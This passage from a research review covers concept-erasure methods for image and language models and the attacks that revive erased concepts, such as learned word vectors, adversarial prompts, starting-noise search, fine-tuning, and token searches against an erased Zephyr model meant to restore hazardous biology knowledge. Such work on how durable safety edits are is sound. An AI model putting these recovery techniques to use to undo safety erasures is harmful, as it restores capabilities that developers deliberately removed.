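The tracing result and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last.

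Hase and colleagues thought that location might matter more for removing a fact than for replacing it, so they also tried edits that only made the true answer less likely. Tracing was no more useful for these edits. It explained at most 3.2% more of the variation in edit success across all their variants and four editing methods.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. The paper still finds some value in tracing, because ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens. The useful bottleneck in a language model may therefore be a position in the text more than a particular layer.

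The depth also varies between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on newer models and again found that early MLP layers mattered in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more. ELM's choice of early layers also rests on a direct comparison of layers, the kind of evidence that Hase and colleagues' findings support using.

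These findings don't necessarily conflict with EMBER, whose edits depend on locating a concept and make erasure more durable. Hase and colleagues compared layers and measured the model's answer straight after the edit, while Suslik and colleagues compared directions within the embeddings and also measured what came back after training. An override that works perfectly straight after the edit can fail after training, since the original fact may still be in the unedited layers.

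### How much the entrance explains

The way the prompt enters Stable Diffusion explains well why a name is easy to erase from it. The matrices UCE changes affect the image only through the prompt, so UCE needs no pictures, no training and, for a single object, no list of things to preserve. An MLP in a language model has no such restriction, which is why ELM includes a retain loss.

The difference in where the prompt enters accounts less well for the amount of text that ELM needs, because ROME and EMBER show that narrow edits are possible in language models too. The number of separate facts in a body of knowledge may matter more. An image test checks only whether a picture looks like a Van Gogh, while Suslik and colleagues wrote 100 questions for each concept. Hazardous biology also has no single name to disconnect. A fair comparison would erase the same narrow concept from both kinds of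 model and test both with equally varied questions.

Editing an image model where the prompt enters does not make erasure permanent. After UCE redirects the word "church", the layers that draw steeples and stained glass keep the same weights, and a text vector that the edit did not cover may still activate them.

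## Negative guidance in image models built like language models

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) removes an appearance from an image diffusion model, while Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) removes a body of facts from a language model, so the two methods differ in both architecture and content. Some newer image generators share features with language models but still produce only pictures. Erasing concepts from these generators gives some indication of whether the difficulties of erasure in text come from the architecture or the content.

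### An image as a sequence of tokens

An autoregressive image model writes a picture the way a language model writes a sentence. A separate tokenizer divides the picture into small patches and replaces each with an entry from a fixed codebook. The model predicts these entries one after another, usually row by row from the top left, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels:

P(image | prompt) = Π_k P(x_k | prompt, x_<k)

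Here x_k is the k-th image token and x_<k are the tokens before it. As in text generation, the model cannot change a token after generating it.

*OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) tested negative guidance on three image models built like language models. Liquid adds 8,192 image tokens to the vocabulary of the language model Gemma-7B and represents a picture with 1,024 of them. Emu3-Gen uses 4,096 tokens per picture. Janus-Pro, which makes smaller pictures, has separate output layers for text and images.

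### The target over image tokens

In Obliviate, the frozen original model first generates a picture from the concept's prompt c, such as "Coca-Cola logo". At each position, this teacher then reads the tokens so far twice, once with c and once with an empty prompt, and a program combines the two sets of logits z:

target logits = z(x_<k) − η [z(c, x_<k) − z(x_<k)]

The student reads the same tokens with the prompt c. Training minimises the KL divergence from the target distribution to the student's, averaged over all positions. In terms of probabilities, the target is

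target(token) ∝ P(token | x_<k) [P(token | x_<k) / P(token | c, x_<k)]^η

This is ELM's target with an empty prompt in place of the novice prefix. Suppose a token that continues the logo has a probability of 0.6 with the prompt and 0.2 without it, while a token for plain metal has a probability of 0.1 with the prompt and 0.3 without it. At η = 2 their weights are 0.2 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.02 and 0.3 × 3² = 2.7, so the model is far more likely to sample the metal token.

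An empty prompt works better in image models than in the earlier Harry Potter example, where it left "Ron" as the most likely answer. Shakibania and colleagues report that without the prompt, the teacher tends to drift towards neutral content even when the partial image already contains the start of something harmful. A partial image seems to constrain what comes next less than a partial sentence about a known fact does.

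The guidance strengths are also much lower than ELM's 500. For nudity, η was 2 on Liquid, 1 on Emu3-Gen and 10 on Janus-Pro. Part of the gap comes from sampling, because these models use classifier-free guidance by default, at scales of 7, 3 and 5 respectively. As with ESD, this can raise the effective strengths to 14, 3 and 50.

### Why a direct copy of ESD failed

*EAR* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier attempt on Janus-Pro, found that applying ESD to randomly chosen patches spoiled the pictures, and that erasing "nudity" had no effect on prompts with the word "naked". Its method adds up the loss over windows of neighbouring tokens and skips windows where the loss is small. This reduced detected nudity from 58% to 25% of images, but raised FID on everyday captions from 25.4 to 50.4. For "church", which ESD had largely failed to erase from Stable Diffusion, the figure fell from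 100% to 11%, with FID at 29.6.

Shakibania and colleagues attribute much of the damage to how earlier work computed the two predictions. It generated one picture with the prompt and another without it, then compared the predictions at the same position. After a few rows the pictures have little in common, so the difference between the predictions no longer isolates the effect of the prompt. On Liquid, this approach ruined the images before it removed the Coca-Cola logo. Giving both predictions the same preceding tokens solved the problem. ELM and ESD don't have this problem because they compare predictions for the same input.

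Training on the whole sequence also helped, showing results within 20 steps, while training on one position at a time had erased nothing after 40. Matching the full target distribution did less damage than training on a single target token. Single-token training erased almost as much nudity from Liquid, but it raised FID to 23.2, compared with 15.4 for the full distribution and 14.2 for the unedited model. Shakibania and colleagues explain that many image tokens are near-synonyms, so training the model to predict just one of them changes it needlessly. At η = 500, ELM's target is also close to a single token, which may be one reason it needs other losses to limit the damage.

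Infinity, which predicts whole grids of tokens at increasing resolution, had a similar problem. In *Closing the Safety Gap*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that errors built up from the coarse grids to the fine ones until the picture collapsed. Giving the teacher and student the same preceding tokens fixed this too, but only if the tokens came from a neutral prompt. Tokens from the concept's own prompt, which Obliviate uses successfully, only partly prevented the collapse.

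Their full method, S-VARE, also has a loss that preserves predictions for neutral prompts. It reduced recognition of erased objects from 94.2% to 4.4%, while recognition of other objects barely changed (76.0% to 75.7%). ESD-x with the same shared tokens erased as much but reduced recognition of other objects to 58.1%. The closed-form method UCE left 92.8% of erased objects recognisable even though Infinity has cross-attention layers for the prompt, so having these layers does not guarantee that a closed-form edit to them will work.

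*ScaleErasure* (2026) describes another difficulty, which is that a single token in a coarse grid covers so much of the picture that it mixes unsafe and unrelated content. The method leaves the weights unchanged and steers only the most relevant logits during generation. It uses the contrast between an unsafe prompt and a safe one, much as ELM uses its two prefixes.

### How much Obliviate erases

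The table shows the percentage of images with detected nudity when the model is given explicit prompts from the T2I-RiskyPrompt benchmark, and FID on unrelated prompts. The supervised baseline inserts the concept into ordinary prompts and trains the model to produce the original prompt's image, so it resembles the noise-based variant of concept ablation.

| Method | Liquid: nudity | Liquid: FID | Emu3-Gen: nudity | Emu3-Gen: FID | Janus-Pro: nudity | Janus-Pro: FID |
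|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.8 | 14.2 | 45.9 | 12.1 | 62.1 | 12.4 |
| Negative prompt | 17.7 | 16.2 | 10.3 | 15.8 | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, adapted | 25.2 | 15.1 | 20.4 | 15.1 | 50.4 | 18.3 |
| Supervised training | 27.3 | 14.6 | 28.0 | 12.8 | 45.7 | 11.9 |
| EAR | – | – | – | – | 28.3 | 31.6 |
| Obliviate | 3.7 | 15.4 | 5.0 | 15.3 | 18.1 | 12.3 |

Obliviate erased the most on all three models, though on Janus-Pro a simple negative prompt did nearly as well. The difference was larger on Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to get around erasure. On those prompts, Obliviate reduced detections on Janus-Pro from 55.8% to 1.1%, while a negative prompt reduced them to 19.0%. On Liquid, Obliviate reduced detections from 91.6% to 3.2%.

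The results depended heavily on the concept. Obliviate cut the detection rate for the Coca-Cola logo from 88–99% to at most 5.2% on every model, while EAR left it at 85.6% on Janus-Pro. Gore was much harder to remove, with 39% of images still flagged on Liquid, 57% on Emu3-Gen and 78% on Janus-Pro. For Van Gogh's style, Obliviate had the best scores on Liquid and Janus-Pro, but supervised training did slightly better on Emu3-Gen.

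The wording of c also mattered. For nudity, a list of related terms, such as "pornography" and "naked body", worked better than the single word. On Emu3-Gen, the list cut average detections from 27.8% to 4.8%. For the logo, replacing the plain name with a description of white lettering on a red background raised detections from 4.1% to 91.2%.

Shakibania and colleagues also varied the guidance strength for nudity:

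| Model | η | Nudity on explicit prompts (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 1 | 7.0 | 14.7 |
| Liquid | 2 | 3.7 | 15.4 |
| Liquid | 3 | 3.2 | 16.1 |
| Liquid | 4 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| Emu3-Gen | 1 | 5.0 | 15.3 |
| Emu3-Gen | 1.5 | 3.2 | 20.6 |
| Emu3-Gen | 2 | 2.6 | 25.6 |
| Janus-Pro | 1 | 33.5 | 12.6 |
| Janus-Pro | 10 | 18.1 | 12.3 |
| Janus-Pro | 12 | 20.4 | 13.1 |

On Liquid, a guidance strength of 2 to 3 best balances removing nudity with preserving image quality. On Emu3-Gen, raising the strength from 1 to 2 removes only a little more nudity and makes the pictures much worse. Janus-Pro tolerates far stronger guidance, so no single value works for every model, even among similar ones.

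### What Obliviate does without

ELM needs passages about the concept, a retain loss, a fluency loss and a careful choice of layers. Obliviate needs only a prompt and one loss, and trains adapters on most of the network's layers. It removed the Coca-Cola logo from Liquid and Emu3-Gen in 30 training steps.

The most surprising difference from ELM is that Obliviate has no fluency loss. Like ELM's erasing loss, Obliviate's doesn't train the student to continue from its own substitutes, because the training pictures come from the original model. The published examples are still coherent scenes with the concept replaced, but the evidence for this is only visual. The FID scores come from unrelated prompts, so they measure damage to other abilities, not the quality of the pictures that replace the erased concept.

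A retain loss might still be useful. When Shakibania and colleagues erased object classes from Janus-Pro, its score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures match detailed prompts, fell from 79.4 to about 75. Combining adapters for several classes also weakened the erasure. The average detection rate was zero when one or two classes were erased, 12% for three and 48% for five.

### Image transformers with joint attention

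Flux and similar models still start from noise and refine the whole picture at every step, but they process the prompt and the picture together. Their attention layers put text tokens and image tokens into one sequence, so there is no separate cross-attention layer to edit. They also predict a velocity v, the direction from noise to image, instead of the noise itself. This second change makes little difference to the formula:

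target = v(x_t) − η [v(x_t, c) − v(x_t)]

For a given noisy image, the velocity is a fixed multiple of the image plus a multiple of the score. The image term cancels in the bracket, leaving the same push away from the concept as in ESD.

*EraseAnything* (Gao, Lu et al., 2025) adapted erasure to Flux, and *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang et al., 2026) extended the method. The later version uses the velocity target at η = 2 and trains small adapters on the layers that compute queries and keys for the text tokens. A second loss reduces attention to the concept's word, and other losses protect unrelated concepts. Training is necessary because if the word's attention is only set to zero, the concept returns when a prompt misspells the word, for instance as "Nikke".

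Flux's text encoder, T5, also causes trouble because it spreads a word's meaning across the prompt. *CGCE* (Nguyen and Patel, 2025) shows that "woman" takes on some of the meaning of a nearby "naked", so removing the vector for "naked" is not enough.

Z-Image goes further than Flux and uses the same weights for text and image tokens. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, found that ordinary fine-tuning with ESD or EraseAnything turned its pictures to noise. Their remedy applies the weight change ΔW only to text tokens:

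image tokens: H_img W

text tokens: H_txt (W + ΔW)

where H holds the tokens' internal vectors. This prevented the collapse, and all the trained methods in their comparison rely on it. The table shows the number of exposed body parts detected on the 4,703-prompt benchmark, and FID on everyday captions.

| Method | Flux: body parts | Flux: FID | Z-Image: body parts | Z-Image: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
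| Unedited | 605 | 21.3 | 649 | 26.3 |
| ESD-x | 506 | 23.1 | 381 | 31.4 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 22.5 | 362 | 32.0 |
| Concept ablation | 344 | 22.7 | 333 | 29.3 |
| UCE | 173 | 30.7 | 157 | 38.4 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 21.8 | 294 | 26.6 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 21.7 | – | – |
| Z-Erase | – | – | 161 | 26.5 |

ESD-u removed about half of the detections on Flux, compared with 83% on Stable Diffusion in its original test. UCE removed more but did the most harm to image quality. In Z-Erase, the velocity target alone left 206 detections and gave an FID of 29.7. Adding a loss that preserves other predictions brought FID back down to 26.4 but raised detections to 235.

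Results from other tests on Flux are more mixed. *Differential Vector Erasure* compares methods by erasing three objects at once and averaging over ten such sets. A classifier still recognised 2% of erased objects after concept ablation, 23% after ESD and 21% after EraseAnything. *FlowErase-RL* reports that on FLUX.1 Schnell, a faster model, ESD removed Van Gogh's style as completely as the newer method did, but left recognition of erased objects at 55% of its original level.

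FlowErase-RL replaces the self-conditioned target with reinforcement learning. The model generates several pictures for a prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. For nudity, the score combines an outside detector with CLIP's rating of how well the picture fits a clean version of the prompt. For objects and styles, the score is CLIP's rating alone. A second reward protects the pictures generated from unrelated prompts, and training uses it more often once erasure is going well.

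Body-part detections fell from 602 to 53. Recognition of erased objects fell to 0.8% of its original level, while recognition of other objects stayed at 98%. The final nudity test used a different detector from the one in training, so the drop in detections was not merely the result of the model learning to evade the training detector. *GEM*, by contrast, keeps a teacher for flow models like Flux and combines it with training over whole generation paths.

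### Tokens, shared weights or facts

Obliviate is good evidence that negative guidance can work when a model generates discrete tokens in order, and that this kind of generation does not by itself require a retain loss and a fluency loss. Obliviate's target is a special case of ELM's, and the method works with moderate guidance.

Shared weights are harder to rule out. The collapse of Z-Image resembles what happened to ELM without its retain loss. But Liquid also uses one network for text and images, and Obliviate trains nearly all of it without a collapse. The two experiments differ in too many other ways, including the loss and learning rate, to show why only Z-Image collapsed.

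Factual content is therefore a plausible cause, though only by elimination, since none of these experiments erased a fact. A picture can still be good without a logo, but a question about a virus has few good answers that avoid the facts. The poor results for gore and for several objects at once suggest that a broad target is also a problem, even when it involves no facts.

Liquid would allow a more direct test, because it also answers questions in text. Researchers could use the same formula to erase Coca-Cola from its pictures and from its answers, then compare how much guidance and how many extra losses each erasure needs.

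## Bringing erased concepts back in diffusion models

Most of the results so far measure what an erased model draws when someone asks for the concept in ordinary words. A recovery attack tests whether the model can still draw the concept when the tester changes the input, the process that turns noise into a picture, or the model's weights. In *LURE*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that changing any one of these can revive an erased concept, and experiments support this for all three.

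### Searching for an input that still works

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) ran the first broad test in the same year that Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) appeared. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, they recovered concepts from all seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of by September 2023.

The researchers had the erased models' weights but did not change them. They also knew which method had produced each model and had a few pictures of each concept from an image search. They used textual inversion, which people normally use to teach a model about a subject of their own. It searches for a new word vector that makes the frozen model reproduce the example pictures. The vector then replaces the concept's name in the prompt.

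The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object, averaged over ten objects.

| Method | Prompt with the object's name (%) | Prompt with the learned vector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 77.9 | – |
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 |
| Concept ablation | 0.04 | 45.5 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 23.0 | 79.5 |
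| Negative prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 |

Results varied widely between objects. After erasure with ESD, parachutes came back in 94.2% of images and churches in 87.4%, but golf balls in only 28.6%. Artistic styles came back more convincingly than objects. Fifty people compared generated images with real works by the same artist, and rated the recovered styles closer to the real works than the unedited model's images were. This may be because the vector comes from the artist's actual works, while the unedited model is given only the artist's name.

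The vector learned by textual inversion mostly recovers what a model can already draw, rather than adding the concept to the model. Two tests by Pham and colleagues support this. Textual inversion worked much worse for concepts that were probably missing from Stable Diffusion's training data. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the second model's data, and inversion worked much worse for the missing digit. Pham and colleagues concluded that the erasure methods act much like input filters, blocking a concept's usual name while other inputs can still produce the concept.

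### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

When prompted for an erased concept, a diffusion model usually draws a coherent picture of something else. This is weak evidence that the concept is gone, because an ordinary model also draws something coherent when prompted with random letters. In "When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?", Lu and colleagues distinguish two changes that erasure may have made inside the model.

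In avoidance, the model can still draw the concept, but the prompt no longer makes it do so. A model that avoids churches draws something else when prompted with "church", yet it might complete a church from a partial image of one. In destruction, the model is unlikely to draw the concept whatever method is used to elicit it. The word "church" may still steer the model towards churches, but it can no longer draw one and produces something similar instead.

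Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten objects and three styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol) from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and ran the same tests on every model. The methods included UCE, two variants of ESD (ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers and ESD-u trains the other layers) and gradient ascent, which makes images of the concept less likely. The task-vector method trains a model to draw the concept more often, then applies the opposite weight change. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and erases those too, and RECE repeats a closed-form edit for the same purpose.

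The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept under three kinds of input. The last column gives the same rate for unrelated concepts, which erasure should have left intact.

| Method | Ordinary prompt (%) | Learned vector (%) | Adversarial prompt (%) | Unrelated concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 71.7 |
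| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 52.8 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 52.2 |

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods appear to erase the concept. A learned vector brings it back at rates from 0.6% to 71.2%, depending on the method. By this test, UCE and ESD-x mostly make the model avoid the concept, and gradient ascent comes closest to destroying it. A single test isn't enough to judge a method, because RECE resisted adversarial prompts well but not a learned vector.

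The images that replace an erased concept are evidence of whether a method destroyed it, separate from how well the method resists recovery. Separate evidence is needed because it would be circular to call a method destructive because it resists recovery and then explain the resistance by the destruction. Gradient ascent and task vectors tend to settle on one substitute, as expected if the prompt still led towards the concept, while ESD's outputs drift towards images the model makes without a prompt, which fits avoidance. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the division between destruction and avoidance is not absolute and that some methods behave differently from one test to the next.

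### What robustness costs

In the table, the methods that best resisted the learned vector also did the most damage to the generation of unrelated concepts. After gradient ascent, the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 52.2% of images, compared with 75.0% after UCE. Lowering the probability of a whole class of pictures probably affects other pictures that share its shapes and textures.

However, the size of this trade-off varies between methods. ESD-u had less than half the recovery rate of ESD-x but lost only about one point more on unrelated concepts. STEREO and task vectors resisted the learned vector equally well, but STEREO lost nearly eight points more on unrelated concepts.

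More computation can also make erasure more robust. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, compared ESD with AdvUnlearn, which uses adversarial training during erasure. Across six concepts, five kinds of recovery attack succeeded an average of 52.7% of the time against ESD and 30.1% against AdvUnlearn. Erasing Van Gogh's style with AdvUnlearn also did less damage to five other artists' styles. A classifier failed to find the requested style in 27.2% of AdvUnlearn's pictures, compared with 37.0% for ESD and 6.2% for the unedited model. But erasing a single object took 53 hours with AdvUnlearn and about three and a half with ESD.

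Li and colleagues' own method, CeFlune, selects a few layers that respond to the concept's prompt and trains only those, with a loss based on ESD's negative guidance. It had the lowest average attack success, 23.7%, and took 36 minutes to erase one object. It also damaged other styles less than ESD did when measured by the classifier, with 22.8% missing. But it lowered the CLIP score for those styles more, from 31.5 to 24.9, while ESD lowered it to 29.1. Whether a method avoids the trade-off can therefore depend on how one measures the damage.

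### Changing how the picture forms

A tester can also interfere with generation without changing the prompt or the weights. Lu and colleagues had the unedited model start a picture of the concept, stopped it after 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps, and had the erased model finish the picture. In a separate test, they added extra noise at every step so that generation could reach images the erased model normally avoids. They ran this test several times and kept the image most similar to the concept.

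| Method | Finished from step 5 (%) | Finished from step 10 (%) | Added noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 |
| ESD-x | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 |
| RECE | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 |
| ESD-u | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 |
| STEREO | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 |
| Task vectors | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

After five steps a picture is still mostly noise, yet UCE's models turned 42.7% of these unfinished pictures into recognisable examples of the erased concept, compared with 78.0% for the unedited model. STEREO suppressed the concept well when starting from step 5 but much less well from step 10. The practical risk is small, because anyone who has the unedited model can let it finish the picture. The test is useful as evidence of what the erased model can still generate.

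The noise results should be read with some caution because keeping the best of several images raises the rate. But standard samplers that add some randomness also produced the concept in about 20% of images for ESD-x and 13% for ESD-u, while the usual deterministic sampler produced it in almost none. Some of ESD's apparent success therefore depends on the sampler. Extra noise also brought back a church in one case where both the learned vector and the adversarial prompt had failed.

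Inpainting gave a less clear result. Lu and colleagues hid part of a picture of the concept and had the erased model fill it in. The classifier recognised the concept in 62–69% of the completed pictures for every method, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. The classifier saw the whole picture, including the parts the model had not drawn, so these rates do not establish that all seven methods failed. When Lu and colleagues used CLIP to score only the filled-in area for similarity to the concept, ESD-u scored 23.9 and gradient ascent 24.8, too close to distinguish avoidance from destruction. Models erased with task vectors had resisted the learned vector, but they could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night*.

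### Finding the right starting noise

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) gave an erased model even more help by running generation backwards from a finished picture of the concept to find starting noise from which the model would redraw it. This worked for all nine erasure methods and all six concepts they tested. For some pictures, they found at least ten clearly different starting points.

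Rusanovsky and colleagues then tested whether such noise was typical of the random noise from which the model normally starts. They compared it with the noise that reproduced ordinary photographs, using a ratio that equals 1 when both are equally typical and rises as the noise for the erased concept becomes less typical. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many erased models scored about the same as the unedited one. They concluded that the erased concepts were still in the models and that full erasure may be intractable.

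Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The starting noise contains 16,384 numbers, as many as the encoded picture, so it can carry much of the picture itself. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a church picture into small squares, shuffled them, and found that the model could roughly redraw even this scrambled version, which it can hardly have learned as a concept. Their measure of how typical the noise is also has a limitation. For standard Gaussian noise z,

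−log p(z) = ‖z‖²/2 + constant

so the measure depends only on the length of the vector. Noise that contains a faint outline of a church can have the same length as purely random noise and count as equally likely. The experiment shows that erased models can still render churches when the noise specifies one in detail. It does not show that they would draw one by chance.

Li and colleagues kept the concept's prompt and searched for starting noise that would make the model generate the concept again. This succeeded for 94.2% of prompts with ESD, 86.5% with UCE and 57.5% with AdvUnlearn. They counted a success if any of 30 images showed the concept. That standard is generous, since ESD's models already showed the concept in 14% of images without an attack. The search also began from noise that reproduced real pictures of the concept. When it began from random noise, success against ESD fell from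 95.4% to 60.8%.

### Retraining on unrelated pictures

People routinely fine-tune public image models on new subjects, so an erasure should survive ordinary training. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that such training often brings the erased concept back, even if none of the new pictures show it. They call this "concept resurgence".

In one test they erased automobiles, ships and birds from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the model for 1,000 steps on a few pictures each of subjects such as trout, roses and oak trees. In another, they erased 100 celebrities and trained the model on 250 pictures of ten others. The table shows, for five of the seven methods, how often the erased concepts were recognisable. MACE combines a closed-form edit with fine-tuning, and the other two additions, SDD and EraseDiff, use only fine-tuning.

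| Method | Objects, before (%) | Objects, after (%) | Celebrities, before (%) | Celebrities, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 19.2 | 99.0 | 14.4 | 95.0 |
| SDD | 0.0 | 35.5 | 55.6 | 96.5 |
| EraseDiff | 0.2 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 69.3 |
| MACE | 4.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 39.1 |
| UCE | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

ESD's erasure of objects was completely undone, while UCE's hardly changed. The effect also depended on the task. When ESD erased Iron Man and the model was then trained on other fictional characters, he came back in only 10% of images. Erasing more concepts at once made resurgence worse for ESD but not for the other methods. With MACE, some erased celebrities started to come back after only 20 training steps.

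The models occasionally drew an erased concept when prompted for something else. For example, one retrained model drew an automobile when prompted for an airplane. Such errors occurred in fewer than 1% of 2,000 prompts for every method, and three methods produced none.

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain resurgence with a simplified model that predicts the noise in a noisy image x_t as Wx_t, where W is a single matrix. They assume that erasure set W's output to zero along the directions belonging to the concept. When training continues on new pictures, the gradient along those directions has a size of at least

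2 √(1 − α_t) √γ

Here α_t is the share of x_t that is picture rather than noise, and γ measures the overlap between the concept's directions and those that the new pictures train. If γ is positive, training on the new pictures pushes the erased part of W away from zero, even if none of them show the concept. The push can have a large effect where the new pictures vary little, because the loss penalizes changes only weakly there.

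The bound is limited, though, because γ is the smallest overlap for any of the new directions and drops to zero if even one is unrelated to the concept. The model also has no prompt, so it cannot explain why some methods resist the concept's return better than others. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE's erasure lasts because the method maps the concept's name directly to a replacement.

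### Why ESD-x and ESD-u change places

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) compared the two ESD variants under retraining in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, published in April. They fine-tuned erased models on 50 to 500 pictures of other subjects, starting with those most similar to the erased concept. They checked the models at ten points, numbered 0 to 9, and counted a concept as revived once a classifier found it in at least 30% of images and its CLIP score was close to the unedited model's.

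| Method | Van Gogh revived at | Van Gogh, highest rate (%) | Golf ball revived at | Golf ball, highest rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | checkpoint 6 | 71.4 | checkpoint 1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | never | 19 | checkpoint 4 | 55.0 |
| UCE | never | 24 | (erasure failed) | 95 |
| Receler | never | 0 | never | 20 |

The golf ball came back after only 50 pictures with ESD-u, while Van Gogh's style never came back with ESD-x. Receler, which adds small erasing modules and trains them against adversarial prompts, kept both concepts erased. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that the style took longer to return than the golf ball because a style depends on many layers, but one style and one object are too few to test this.

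Lu and colleagues found the opposite ranking of the two ESD variants with a learned vector, which recovered concepts about twice as often from ESD-x as from ESD-u. This is probably because ESD-x changes how the model processes the prompt but leaves the layers that generate the image intact, so a suitable new vector can still make them produce the erased concept. ESD-u alters those layers, and every vector has to act through them.

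During retraining, every new picture trains the drawing layers, whatever its caption, and can gradually undo what ESD-u did to them. Retraining is less likely to repair the link between Van Gogh's name and his style, because none of the captions mention him.

Aladawi and colleagues give a similar explanation, but they don't apply it consistently. For Van Gogh, they argue that the link ESD-x broke is hard to restore, but when the golf ball returns despite an added defence, they argue that restoring the link takes less training than relearning the object's appearance.

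Suriyakumar and colleagues provide some independent support. When they varied which layers ESD trained, erasing through cross-attention reduced resurgence, and training all the layers reduced it slightly more. But the choice of layers cannot be the whole explanation, because their main ESD tests seem to have used cross-attention too, as UCE does, and the models still lost nearly all of the erasure.

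### Protecting an erasure against retraining

Aladawi and colleagues also tried to make existing erasures last. Their method continues the erasure training for 100 steps but removes the part of each weight update that would affect a chosen set of similar concepts. This is meant to place the erasure where later training on similar pictures is less likely to disturb it.

With this protection, Van Gogh's style no longer returned to the ESD-u model, though its highest rate, 28.6%, was just below the 30% threshold. The golf ball returned at checkpoint 4 instead of checkpoint 1, but only when the chosen objects looked like a golf ball, such as pearls and eggs. With other sports balls, it returned at checkpoint 2. For ESD-x, the protection did not change when the golf ball returned.

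A competing defence, Meta-Unlearning, simulates later retraining during erasure. It kept the golf ball erased throughout, but Van Gogh's style returned at checkpoint 7. It took about two hours, compared with six minutes for the projection method. Neither defence kept both concepts erased in the full test.

### Retraining on the concept itself

In November 2026, Li and colleagues reported a result that seems to contradict the April one. They erased Van Gogh's style with six methods, added small trainable adapters to each model and trained only the adapters on captioned pictures in his style. After 100 steps, the style was missing from 1.5–18.5% of images for ESD, UCE, ConceptPrune and SPM. CeFlune's erasure disappeared completely. Only AdvUnlearn's erasure largely held, with the style still missing from 72.5% of images, down from 92%.

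Li and colleagues do not specify which ESD variant they used for Van Gogh, so it may have been ESD-u, which also failed in April. Even so, the variant cannot explain the whole difference, because UCE kept Van Gogh's style erased in April but not in November.

The more important difference is that Aladawi and colleagues trained on no pictures in Van Gogh's style, while Li and colleagues used a set of 2,000 generated by the unedited model. Training took one picture per step, so at most 100 of them were enough. The adapters were in the attention layers, where they could directly rebuild the link between his name and his style. The November test also used a looser criterion, counting a picture as Van Gogh if his name was among the classifier's ten most likely artists.

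The two studies therefore measure different things. If a model can draw an erased concept again without training on pictures of it, it must have kept much of what it needs to do so, whereas a model retrained on such pictures may partly be learning the concept again. To distinguish retained knowledge from new learning, one would have to give the same training to a model that had never seen a Van Gogh and compare how fast the two models learned. Pham and colleagues excluded retraining on the concept from their tests because they considered it a trivial way to undo an erasure.

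Fine-tuning is still a realistic way to bring back an erased concept. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) restored concepts to ESD and UCE models with two kinds of light fine-tuning. One was DreamBooth, a popular method for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures. The other was ESD's own training with the guidance reversed, so that it pushed the model towards the concept. Liu and Zhang point out that erasure conflicts with personalisation, because the tools that let users add their own subjects to an image model also let them put back what its developers removed.

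## Bringing erased knowledge back in language models, and how the two compare

Light retraining undoes most erasures in image models. Gandikota and colleagues reported better resistance for Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) when they attacked their own erased version of Zephyr-7B. In one test, a program searched for 20 extra tokens that would make the model answer questions about the erased subject. It succeeded within 200 steps on the unedited model but had found nothing after more than 5,000 on the erased one. Another search method, BEAST, also failed on the erased model.

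Both searches looked for open-ended answers. ELM's fluency loss trains the model to change the subject in that situation, so the searches tested this behavior as well as whether the erased knowledge remained.

Gandikota and colleagues also retrained the erased model on the forget text. Accuracy on the WMDP quiz rose from 29.7% to 42.2% in biology and from 27.2% to 29.4% in cybersecurity. To compare such gains across tests, one can express them as a share of what the erasure removed:

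share recovered = (score after attack − score after erasure) / (original score − score after erasure)

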